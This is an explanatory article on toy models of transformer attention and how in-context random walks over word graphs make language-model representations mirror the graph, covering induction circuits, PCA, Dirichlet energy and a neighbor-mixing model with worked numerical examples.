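# Toy models of attention and the geometry of token representations in transformers

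## How attention mixes tokens and how the resulting geometry is measured

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use an operation called attention to combine information from different words of a text. A toy model of attention is a simplified mathematical version of this operation. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Attention moves each point by adding a weighted average computed from the words up to that place in the text. Researchers use toy models to learn which arrangements of points this averaging produces on its own, then compare them with the arrangements they measure in trained models.

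When a trained language model reads a random walk over a grid whose nodes carry unrelated words, its internal vectors for those words become arranged like the grid. Some researchers think the model forms this arrangement to predict the next word, while others think it is a by-product of the averaging that attention performs. Judging between these views requires knowing what attention does to a vector and how pictures of the vectors are made.

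### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table called the embedding assigns a vector to each token in the vocabulary, and some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. The model uses the final vector at position i to compute probabilities for the token at position i + 1.

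Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and this sum is the token's representation at that layer. A word that occurs twice in a text starts from the same embedding both times, but its two representations diverge because different words come before each occurrence.

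Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so one token's vector can depend on other tokens only through attention. Any geometry that reflects the order of words in a particular text, or which words appear together, must therefore enter through attention, even if the feed-forward networks reshape it afterwards. This is the reason to keep attention in a toy model and remove other parts instead.

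### The attention update

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position i by learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. In the standard formula, which *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) sets out, the head divides each score by the square root of D, the number of entries in a query, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

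$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D})} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i.$$

The zeros for later positions are the causal mask. During training the whole text is present at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the mask, a position could attend to the token it has to predict.

The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the result back into the residual stream. Leaving aside the normalization that most models apply to a vector before a layer reads it, one head makes the update

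$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

Each head contributes one such sum. The product $W_O W_V$ is the value-output map. Elhage and colleagues stress that its role is separate from that of the attention weights, which determine the positions a head takes information from. The map determines what part of each vector arrives and in which direction it points.

The weights form the mixing matrix A, with one row for each receiving position and one column for each source. The causal mask makes A lower-triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, and the softmax gives every row non-negative entries that sum to one. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) defines an attention map by exactly these two properties. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix X, the update is $X^{\text{new}} = X + A X (W_O W_V)^{\mathsf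 T}$. The mixing matrix multiplies X from the left and combines positions, while the value-output map multiplies from the right and combines coordinates.

In an untrained network, the queries and keys are still unrelated, so the scores are close to zero and the softmax spreads the weight evenly. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) models this case with a mixing matrix whose row i has the entry 1/i in each of its first i columns. The third token, for example, receives a third of each of the first three tokens.

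### Three words in two dimensions

In this example, the words in the sequence "apple bird milk" have the two-dimensional vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, 0). For bird, one head computes a scaled score of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 with apple and 0 with itself. Exponentiating these scores gives 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4. For milk, the scores with apple, bird and milk are 0, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0, which give weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Apple comes first, so it can only attend to itself. If the value-output map leaves the vectors unchanged, the update is as follows.

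| Token | Start | Weight on apple | Weight on bird | Weight on milk | Weighted average | Start plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (4, 0) | (8, 0) |
| bird | (0, 4) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 5) |
| milk | (−4, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | (0, 2) | (−4, 2) |

The three middle columns are the mixing matrix. Each row sums to one, so every weighted average lies inside the triangle formed by the three starting points. Bird has turned toward apple, reducing the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 59. But the distance between them has grown from 5.7 to 7.1, because adding the average made both vectors longer. Whether mixing brings two words closer can therefore depend on whether we measure angles or distances.

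The mixing matrix alone does not determine the geometry. Suppose the weights stay the same, but the value-output map now preserves the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Milk's average (0, 2) then becomes (0, 0), so milk stays where it was, although the head still puts half its weight on bird.

### Previous-token heads and induction circuits

Researchers name some heads in trained models after their regular attention patterns. A previous-token head attends mainly to the preceding position, so its mixing matrix has large entries just below the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. An induction head attends to the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current token.

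A previous-token head and an induction head together predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Suppose the text is "apple bird milk sand apple". At the second position, the previous-token head adds a trace of apple to the residual stream of bird. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from apple at the fifth position, which matches the key at the second position because of that trace. The head attends to the second position and copies bird from it, raising the probability that bird comes next. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. It cannot form in a single layer because the trace has to be in place before the induction head computes its keys.

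Some papers use "induction head" for the whole mechanism. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post on the grid experiment, uses the term only for the second head and calls the combination an induction circuit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) looked for such heads in large models by feeding the models random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such a text, so a head that promotes the right continuation must be relying on the earlier copy. The blog post applies the idea to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each test text is a sequence of 32 random tokens followed by the same sequence. A head's previous-token score is its average attention weight on the position one step back. Its induction score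 is its average weight, over the second half of the text, on the position 31 steps back, which holds the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The heads, 1,024 in all, are ranked by these scores.

### Geometry, class means and principal components

The geometry of a set of representations means the distances between them, the directions in which they differ, and any low-dimensional shape they form, such as a line, a ring, a grid or a few tight clusters. Researchers usually can't see this geometry directly, but Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, made it visible by training a complete transformer whose vectors have only two entries. The model reads digits and plus signs, and after each plus sign it must output the most recent even number. In the trained embedding, the six even numbers are far apart from one another, the five odd numbers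 are close together in a different region, and the plus sign is far from both groups. This arrangement suits the task because the model must distinguish the even numbers but never has to retrieve an odd one.

Researchers need two reductions to study the representations of a model with thousands of dimensions. The first is to average over occurrences of each word. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper that reported the grid pictures, averages each word's representations at one layer over the 50 most recent tokens. This class mean stands for the word at that point in the text. The window is limited to recent positions because the representations change as the model reads on. A short window makes the means noisy, because with 16 equally frequent words, 50 positions contain about three occurrences of each. The blog post on induction circuits uses the last 200 positions, which contain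 about twelve. In either case, averaging hides how much the occurrences of a word differ, including any difference that depends on the preceding word.

The second reduction is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average of all the points, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains that these directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. A plot of the first two components is the two-dimensional projection that preserves the most variance. Sixteen class means can vary in at most 15 independent directions after their average is subtracted, so the plot can leave out up to 13 of them.

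Principal component analysis (PCA) can discard information that matters. It subtracts the average, which removes whatever all the words have in common, and this is often an advantage. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, center their data before every measurement because a few directions can dominate similarity scores while contributing little to a model's behavior. Dropping the later components, however, can hide relevant structure. When Park and colleagues labeled a ring with the days of the week in scrambled order, the first two components showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, so a plot of the first two would have missed it. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measures a similar loss in T5, a text model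 from Google. The averaged representations of a text and of the same text with all its words shuffled had a cosine similarity of 0.777, where 1 means the same direction. After PCA reduced the representations from 512 dimensions to 32, the similarity was 0.966, so most of the sensitivity to word order was lost.

A component can also account for a large share of the variance without being meaningful. At one layer of the language model in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the first component held 92.2% of the variance and tracked the length of the vectors almost perfectly. Scaling all vectors to the same length reduced its share to 26.1%. For reasons like these, careful studies report numerical measures alongside plots. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports the Dirichlet energy, which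 adds up the squared distances between the representations of connected nodes, and a distance correlation, which rises as the representations match the graph more closely.

### What makes a model of attention a toy

The most common simplification is to fix the attention weights. In a real transformer, these weights depend on the token representations, which depend in turn on the attention weights of every earlier layer, and most attempts at proof fail because of this circular dependence. Yang and colleagues avoid it by assuming a pattern of attention and deriving what follows for the representations. With fixed weights and nothing nonlinear between the layers, the final vectors are a linear function of the initial ones, and two rounds of mixing amount to multiplying two mixing matrices. However, a model with fixed weights cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

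The use of fixed attention weights has some experimental support. Adler and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model with fixed positional patterns and lost no translation quality. This suggests that a model can learn to work with such patterns, but an existing model may still depend heavily on weights that change with the text.

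Many toy models also set the value-output map to the identity. The update then becomes $X^{\text{new}} = (I + A)X$, which applies the same matrix to every coordinate, so the result depends only on the starting vectors and the mixing matrix. This makes the model much clearer, but no single head in a normal model can implement an identity value-output map. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions while the residual stream has many more, so its value-output map must lose most directions.

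The map also keeps pieces of information apart. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds that after two heads have acted in turn, a residual stream is a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions. The maps can place each embedding in its own subspace for later heads to use. Without the map, the embeddings would share the same space. "Bird" after "apple" and "apple" after "bird" would then get the same vector, the sum of the two embeddings, and an induction head could no longer distinguish a position that holds "apple" from one that follows it.

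Feed-forward networks are the third component that toy models usually omit. They make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call their absence a major weakness of their analysis. Removing them keeps the mathematics linear. The omission matters less for studying where information travels than for studying the final shapes, because these networks cannot move information between positions but can change the arrangement that attention produces. Elhage and colleagues also leave out layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, because most of it can be absorbed into neighboring weights. The rescaling itself cannot be absorbed, and in the three-word example it would have undone the growth in length that pushed apple and bird apart.

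Some toy models also change how attention's output is added to the residual stream. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* replaces the addition with a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$, where $M$ is the uniform mixing matrix and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each layer mixes the tokens. Each row of the combined matrix still sums to one, so stacked layers keep averaging the token vectors, and the vectors do not grow.

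The simplest version is the neighbor mixing in the blog post on induction circuits. It starts with a random vector for each word and, in a single step, adds the average vector of that word's neighbors in the graph. The random vectors contain no information about the graph, so any map that appears afterwards must come from the mixing.

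## Word representations that come to mirror a graph

When a text uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way, a language model could keep the meanings it learned in training or take up the new ones. Park and colleagues designed their grid experiment to test which happens inside the model. They drew on conceptual role semantics, a theory that the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to other concepts. If a model takes up the new meanings, giving familiar words new relations should change their representations. Earlier studies did something similar by showing people images in an order that followed a hidden graph. Brain scans then showed a representation of the graph in the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex.

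### The graph tracing task

In the graph tracing task, each node of a graph carries a word. The model reads a text that follows the graph's edges and has to predict a word that could come next. For the main experiment, Park and colleagues placed 16 common words at random on a 4×4 grid and connected each word to the ones directly above, below and beside it. A random walk over this grid moves from each word to a randomly chosen neighbor, which produces a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" that doesn't mention the grid.

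They also used a ring of ten words and a honeycomb of 30 words, in which each word has at most three neighbors. The text for the ring is a list of randomly chosen neighboring pairs instead of a walk. The ring's words are all fruits and vegetables, so they are more closely related than the words on the grid, and the experiment shows what happens to their existing associations.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the pictures show the first two principal components of its class means. Park and colleagues ran one text for each node in the graph, each starting from a different word, so that every word occurred within the 50-position window.

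As the grid walk lengthens from 200 to 400 to 1,400 words, the class means at layer 26 look more and more like the grid. By 1,400 words, neighbors in the grid are mostly neighbors in the plot. The arrangement also changes with depth. In the ring example, the representations of apple and orange are close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the new ring, and the separation becomes clearer as the text gets longer.

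Park and colleagues found similar maps in four other models from Meta and Google. In the smallest, which has about one billion parameters, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* extends the result to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and to OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. Most combinations of model and graph formed the map as the text grew, but OLMo 2 formed the map of a 16-word line quickly and lost it much later in the text.

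### Days of the week in a new order

Park and colleagues used the days of the week to test new relations against ones the model had already learned. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange these words in a circle, in calendar order. The new ring connected non-consecutive days, and the text again consisted of pairs of neighbors on this ring.

At layer 21, the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth principal components, and the calendar circle still accounted for more of the variation between the word representations. The model had therefore added the new arrangement without replacing the old one.

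The model's predictions changed more completely. At first it predicted days according to the calendar. This tendency dropped sharply within a few examples and then faded slowly, while predictions that followed the new ring became dominant over the several hundred examples of the test. The arrangement that dominates the plot therefore does not necessarily dominate the predictions.

### Dirichlet energy

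Alongside the plots, Park and colleagues computed the Dirichlet energy of the representations. If $x_i$ is the representation of word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise, the energy is

$$E(X) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts every edge twice. The examples below count each edge once, which halves the energy and changes nothing else.

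A ring of four words, apple–bird–milk–sand and back to apple, can be placed on the corners of a square at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the words go around the square in the order of the ring, every edge is a side of the square with a squared length of 2, and the energy, the sum of the squared edge lengths, is 8. Swapping bird and milk turns two of the four edges, apple–bird and milk–sand, into diagonals with a squared length of 4, which raises the energy to 12.

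| Edge | Squared length, ring order | Squared length, bird and milk swapped |
|---|---|---|
| apple–bird | 2 | 4 |
| bird–milk | 2 | 2 |
| milk–sand | 2 | 4 |
| sand–apple | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | 8 | 12 |

Low energy alone does not show that the words form a ring. Shrinking the second square to half its size lowers its energy to 3, even though the words are still in the wrong order, and putting all four words on one point lowers it to zero. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* therefore divides the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words. This sum is 16 for both original placements, which gives 0.5 for the correct order and 0.75 for the swapped one. Resizing the square does not change these ratios. The paper's other measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two representations with the number of steps between their words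 in the graph, so it also accounts for words that are far apart.

Park and colleagues guarded against the same problem by centering the representations and dividing by their standard deviation before computing the energy. The resulting curves were noisier but qualitatively similar. For the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the standardized energy stays between about 0.20 and 0.24, while the original energy ranges from about 0.02 to 0.10. This suggests that much of the original fall came from all the words moving closer together, not neighbors in particular. Standardizing also amplifies noise in directions that hardly vary, which could hide part of a real effect.

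### Spectral embeddings and the principal components

Dirichlet energy also provides a way to draw a graph. Each word is assigned a single number, and the squares of these numbers must add up to one so that they can't all shrink to zero. The assignment with the lowest energy, $z^{(1)}$, gives every word the same number, so it has zero energy and contains no information about the graph. The next assignment, $z^{(2)}$, has the lowest energy among those at right angles to $z^{(1)}$, so its entries add up to zero. The third, $z^{(3)}$, has the lowest energy among those at right angles to both, and so on. These assignments are the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has each word's number of neighbors on the diagonal and −1 for every edge.

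The spectral embedding places word i at the point $(z^{(2)}_i, z^{(3)}_i)$. For the four-word ring, $z^{(2)}$ is proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and $z^{(3)}$ to (0, 1, 0, −1), so the embedding is the square with the words in the correct order. Both patterns have an energy of 2. The only remaining pattern, $z^{(4)}$, is proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1). It changes sign along every edge and has an energy of 4.

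Park and colleagues proved that representations with minimal Dirichlet energy have the spectral embedding as their first two principal components, as long as the words do not collapse to a point or a line. The proof starts by writing the matrix H, with one row per word, as a sum of separate patterns. Each pattern $u_k$ assigns a number to every word, has a direction of its own in the model's high-dimensional space, and has a strength $\sigma_k$. Both the patterns and the directions are at right angles to one another, so their energies simply add up:

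$$E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E(u_k).$$

Without a constraint, minimizing the energy would set every strength to zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the largest strength is at least $\epsilon_1$, the next at least $\epsilon_2$, and so on down to $\epsilon_s$, where these minimum values are positive and all different. Reducing a strength can never raise the energy, so each one drops to its minimum. Each pattern's contribution to the energy is proportional to the square of its strength, so the energy is lowest when the smoothest pattern, $z^{(1)}$, has the greatest strength, $z^{(2)}$ the next greatest, and $z^{(3)}$ the one after that.

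With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 on the four-word ring, this choice gives a total of 9 × 0 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. Replacing $z^{(2)}$ with the jagged pattern $z^{(4)}$ would raise the total to 9 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18.

PCA then subtracts the average of all the words. This removes $z^{(1)}$, which is the same for every word, and leaves the other patterns unchanged because their entries sum to zero. The strongest remaining pattern is $z^{(2)}$, so it becomes the first principal component, and $z^{(3)}$ becomes the second. The plot therefore shows the spectral embedding, possibly stretched along one axis.

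The measured components come close to this prediction. The absolute cosine similarity between the first component and $z^{(2)}$ was 0.950 for the grid, 0.942 for the ring and 0.745 for the honeycomb, and the second component gave nearly the same figures. Yang and colleagues point out that the grid's second and third patterns have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the map is an equally good spectral embedding. The same is true of a ring. Comparing single components is therefore meaningful only once the map's orientation is fixed.

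The spectral embedding also helps explain why the spacing in the grid pictures is wider in the middle and narrower toward the edges. Park and colleagues attributed this to the walk, which visits the inner words more often. Yang and colleagues instead propose that attention, by averaging over past occurrences, gives more weight to edges between frequent words and so distorts the graph that the representations reflect. But some narrowing would occur even if all words were equally frequent. In the spectral embedding of an ordinary 4×4 grid, the columns lie at positions proportional to −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the outer gaps are about 71% as wide as the middle one.

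Based on the theorem and the measurements, Park and colleagues proposed the energy-minimization hypothesis, which holds that the model internally carries out a process that lowers the Dirichlet energy as the context grows. This resembles the implicit optimization that other researchers had proposed for in-context learning in simpler settings. The theorem gives the hypothesis limited support because it describes representations at minimum energy, while the hypothesis predicts only that energy falls. The theorem also assumes the minimum strengths that prevent collapse without explaining what in a transformer would maintain them. Other processes that favor smooth patterns could produce the same picture, and Yang and colleagues derive both the fall in energy and its leveling off above zero from repeated mixing.

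### When energy falls and accuracy rises

Park and colleagues measured performance by what they call rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to all valid neighbors of the current word. On the line apple–car–bird–water, for example, the accuracy after "car" is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the 4×4 grid experiment and reports an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

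In all five models and on all three kinds of graph, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations to reflect the graph's structure and then uses that structure to make valid predictions.

The order of events is compatible with this reading but doesn't establish it, because one underlying process could lower the energy early and improve the predictions later. The map could also be a by-product of heads that mix each word with its predecessor, as argued in the post on induction circuits. Low energy and a recognizable map also appear at different times. On the 16-word grid, Park and colleagues place the start of the steep rise in accuracy at about 26 words, but in their pictures the grid takes shape between 200 and 1,400 words, so much of the visible reorganization happened after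 the model had begun to improve.

Accuracy rises slowly with the logarithm of context length, then much faster after a fairly distinct point. Park and colleagues fitted a straight line to each phase and took the point where the lines meet as the transition. They repeated this for grids of 16 to 361 words, rings of 10 to 1,000, and honeycombs of several sizes. Larger graphs had later transitions. On the grids and honeycombs, the transition point followed a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of the graph's size.

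They suggested an analogy with bond percolation, in which edges are added at random between separate nodes. At a critical number of edges, many small clusters join into one large cluster. Connectedness also affects Dirichlet energy. Suppose a model has learned only two edges of the four-word ring, apple–bird and milk–sand. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) then has zero energy because it is constant along both edges, but it only shows which words belong to the same piece. In a graph with many pieces, such patterns would fill the leading components, and no map would appear until the pieces joined.

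Park and colleagues call the analogy with percolation loose, mainly because their graphs are small and a proper test would need sizes that differ by at least a factor of 100. The grid texts also fit the analogy poorly, because the edges traced by a random walk always form a single connected cluster. The ring texts use random pairs and so are closer to percolation. But on the ten-word ring, the transition comes after about 13 examples, when on average two or three of the ten edges have not yet appeared and the ring is still in pieces.

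### The memorization baseline

A model could also do well at this task by remembering which words followed the current word earlier in the text and predicting one of them. In a random walk, every such word is a valid neighbor. Park and colleagues tested this possibility with a simple baseline. It scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 if it has not. If every word is equally likely at each step, the expected score in a graph of n words after l words of text is

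$$p_1 = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

A stricter version needs two earlier appearances before it scores 1. Its expected score is

$$p_2 = p_1 - \frac{l}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}.$$

For a 25-word grid, the two versions score 0.64 and 0.26 after 25 words, and 0.98 and 0.91 after 100 words. Neither curve matched the slow and fast phases in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was probably doing something more interesting than copying.

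The comparison rules out only a copier with perfect recall after seeing a word once or twice. A real copying mechanism could be gradual. Suppose, for illustration, that after a word has appeared k times, a model puts k/(k + 3) of its probability on the words that followed it and the rest on words that are not valid. Its accuracy would be 0.25 after one appearance, 0.57 after four and 0.84 after 16, which on a 25-word grid correspond to roughly 25, 100 and 400 words of text. Plotted against the logarithm of context length, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly and then more steeply, so fitting two straight lines to its early part would also produce a transition point. Doubling the number of words in the graph would double the text needed for each level of accuracy, which is also a power law. This doesn't show that Llama copies in this way, only that neither the two phases nor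 the scaling with graph size rules out copying.

The honeycomb results support the same conclusion. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, the model generally scored below both versions of the baseline. Park and colleagues thought this might indicate a different underlying process, but imperfect copying would also score below a baseline that assumes perfect copying. Accuracy clearly above the one-sighting curve would be stronger evidence against copying, because a model that had learned the shape of the grid could predict neighbors that had not yet appeared together.

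Even that comparison would need a better curve. The formula treats the words as independent draws, but the third word of a walk on the 4×4 grid has at least a 1/4 chance of repeating the first, because the walk can step back. The formula gives 0.12. It also gives a new word a score of zero, although guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19.

Counting occurrences in the actual texts avoids assuming that draws are independent. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3×3 and 4×4 grids. At each position in their walks, the researchers checked whether the current word had already appeared followed by another word, once or at least twice. They interpret the resulting curves as marking when copying becomes possible, not as upper bounds on what a model can learn about the graph.

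### Moving a word to another node

Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether the principal components affect the model's predictions. They took the representation of the last word in a text and changed only its coordinates along the first two components, replacing them with a target word's average coordinates over the last 200 positions. If the coordinates work like a position on a map, the model should now predict neighbors of the target instead of neighbors of the word it has just read. They did this in 1,000 random contexts, using each of the other words in the graph as a target.

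The table gives the share of cases in which the model's most likely next word was a neighbor of the target.

| Change to the last word's representation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| A random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| First two components set to the target's | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three components set to the target's | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

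Even without an intervention, the scores are not zero, because two words can share neighbors. Changing two of a representation's 4,096 coordinates more than tripled the score on the grid, so these directions influence the output. The picture of the grid needs only two components, but changing a third raised the score further, so other directions also carry relevant information. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome reports that removing directions instead of changing them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%.

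Park and colleagues describe their method as rudimentary and the causal relationship as incomplete. The experiment also does not show how the model uses the coordinates. Each word has its own place in the plane, so its coordinates identify the word as well as its position in the graph. A model could therefore make predictions without using any map, by looking up which words had followed the current word earlier in the text. Changing the coordinates could make it look up the target word instead, and it would then predict the target's neighbors.

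## Mixing each token once with its predecessor

In a random walk over a graph, the word before "bird" is always one of bird's neighbors. A previous-token head therefore adds information about a neighbor to each word's representation. The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses a toy model to test whether this mixing alone could produce the grid that Park and colleagues found.

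### The toy model

The toy model replaces the transformer with 16 random vectors, one for each node of the 4×4 grid. Each vector has 4,096 entries, as many as the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A single step then adds to each vector the average of its neighbors' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j ,$$

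where N(i) is the set of neighbors of node i. PCA of the starting vectors shows a shapeless cloud. PCA of the mixed vectors shows a clear 4×4 grid. The model involves no training and makes no predictions.

The ring apple–bird–milk–sand shows how this happens. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. The four starting vectors a, b, m and s are therefore all about equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and nothing about them suggests a ring. After mixing, they become:

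| Word | Mixed vector |
|---|---|
| apple | a + (b + s)/2 |
| bird | b + (a + m)/2 |
| milk | m + (b + s)/2 |
| sand | s + (a + m)/2 |

Apple and milk received the same addition, so their difference is still a − m. Likewise, the difference between bird and sand is still b − s. Both pairs now have the same midpoint, (a + b + m + s)/2. Two segments of equal length that cross at right angles at their midpoints are the diagonals of a square, so the tetrahedron has flattened into a square with the words in ring order. If the starting vectors have length 1, mixing reduces the distance between neighbors from 1.41 to 1 and leaves opposite words 1.41 apart.

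### From the previous token to the average neighbor

A previous-token head adds one predecessor at a time, while the toy model adds an average over all neighbors. This average comes from the class means. If each occurrence of a word is the sum of its own vector and its predecessor's, the mean over many occurrences is the word's own vector plus an average of its neighbors' vectors, each weighted by how often that neighbor came before the word.

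On the grid, these weights are equal in the long run, even though the walk visits inner words more often than corner words. For example, a word on the edge of the grid can be next to both a corner word, which has two neighbors, and an inner word, which has four. The walk visits the inner word twice as often as the corner word, but it moves from the inner word to the edge word only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time from the corner. The two effects cancel, as they do for a random walk on any graph with undirected edges.

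The texts that Park and colleagues used for rings consist of random pairs of neighbors on the ring, so only the second word of each pair follows a neighbor. The first follows whatever word ended the previous pair. Averaged over many pairs, mixing in this preceding word adds the same vector to every word, and PCA removes it. Neighbor mixing should therefore work on these texts too, but at about half strength.

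### Why PCA recovers the graph

The post demonstrates the grid by simulation, but a short calculation also explains it. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the starting vectors. Let P be the neighbor-averaging matrix, whose row i has the entry 1/|N(i)| for each neighbor of word i and zeros elsewhere. The mixed vectors are the rows of (I + P)E, and their inner products with one another are

$$(I+P)\,EE^{\mathsf T}(I+P)^{\mathsf T} \approx d\,(I+P)(I+P)^{\mathsf T},$$

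where d = 4,096 is the number of dimensions. The approximation holds because each starting vector has a squared length of about 4,096, while the inner product of two different ones is typically around 64 in size, less than 2% of that.

PCA can be computed from this table of inner products alone. Once the vectors are centered, the table's leading eigenvector gives the words' coordinates on the first principal component, up to scale, and its eigenvalue gives the variance along that component. The random vectors do not appear in the approximate formula, so the PCA picture depends only on P.

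If every word has the same number of neighbors, P is symmetric and its eigenvectors are the patterns of the spectral embedding. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ, the average over a word's neighbors is λ times the word's own number. Smooth patterns have λ close to 1, because neighbors have similar numbers. A pattern that switches sign along every edge has λ = −1. Adding the neighbor average multiplies a pattern by 1 + λ, so its variance becomes (1 + λ)². The smoothest patterns end up with the most variance, so PCA plots them first.

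Park and colleagues derived the same picture by minimizing Dirichlet energy, but the toy model doesn't minimize anything. Their theorem had to assume a minimum strength for each pattern, whereas in the toy model the graph sets the strengths.

On a ring of ten words, the patterns are waves. A pattern with k waves around the ring has λ = cos 36k°. Each k from 1 to 4 has two such patterns, a quarter of a wave apart. For k = 5, the only pattern alternates between positive and negative from one word to the next. The table also gives the variances for a model that replaces each word by the average of its neighbors instead of adding that average to the word.

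| Waves around the ring | Number of patterns | λ | Variance before mixing | Word plus neighbor average | Neighbor average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 3.27 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.31 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 5 (alternating) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before mixing, all nine patterns have equal variance, so any two of them account for 22% of the total. After mixing, the two single-wave patterns account for 6.55 out of 11, or about 60%. Plotting one against the other puts the ten words on a circle in the right order.

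The words on the 4×4 grid have two, three or four neighbors, so P is no longer symmetric and the match with the spectral embedding is only approximate. Solving the grid numerically gives two equally strong leading patterns, one running from left to right and one from top to bottom. Together they account for about 37% of the variance, compared with 13% before mixing. In the two middle rows of the resulting grid, the outer gaps are about half as wide as the middle gap, compared with 71% as wide in the spectral embedding. One round of mixing can therefore produce the crowding toward the edges seen in the published pictures, even if every neighbor has equal weight.

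### Words that already have a geometry

Real word vectors are not random, and those for the days of the week start out in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to a symmetry in ordinary text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word-embedding models. As in the ten-word ring, the similarity of two words depends only on how far apart they are around a circle, which makes the principal components waves.

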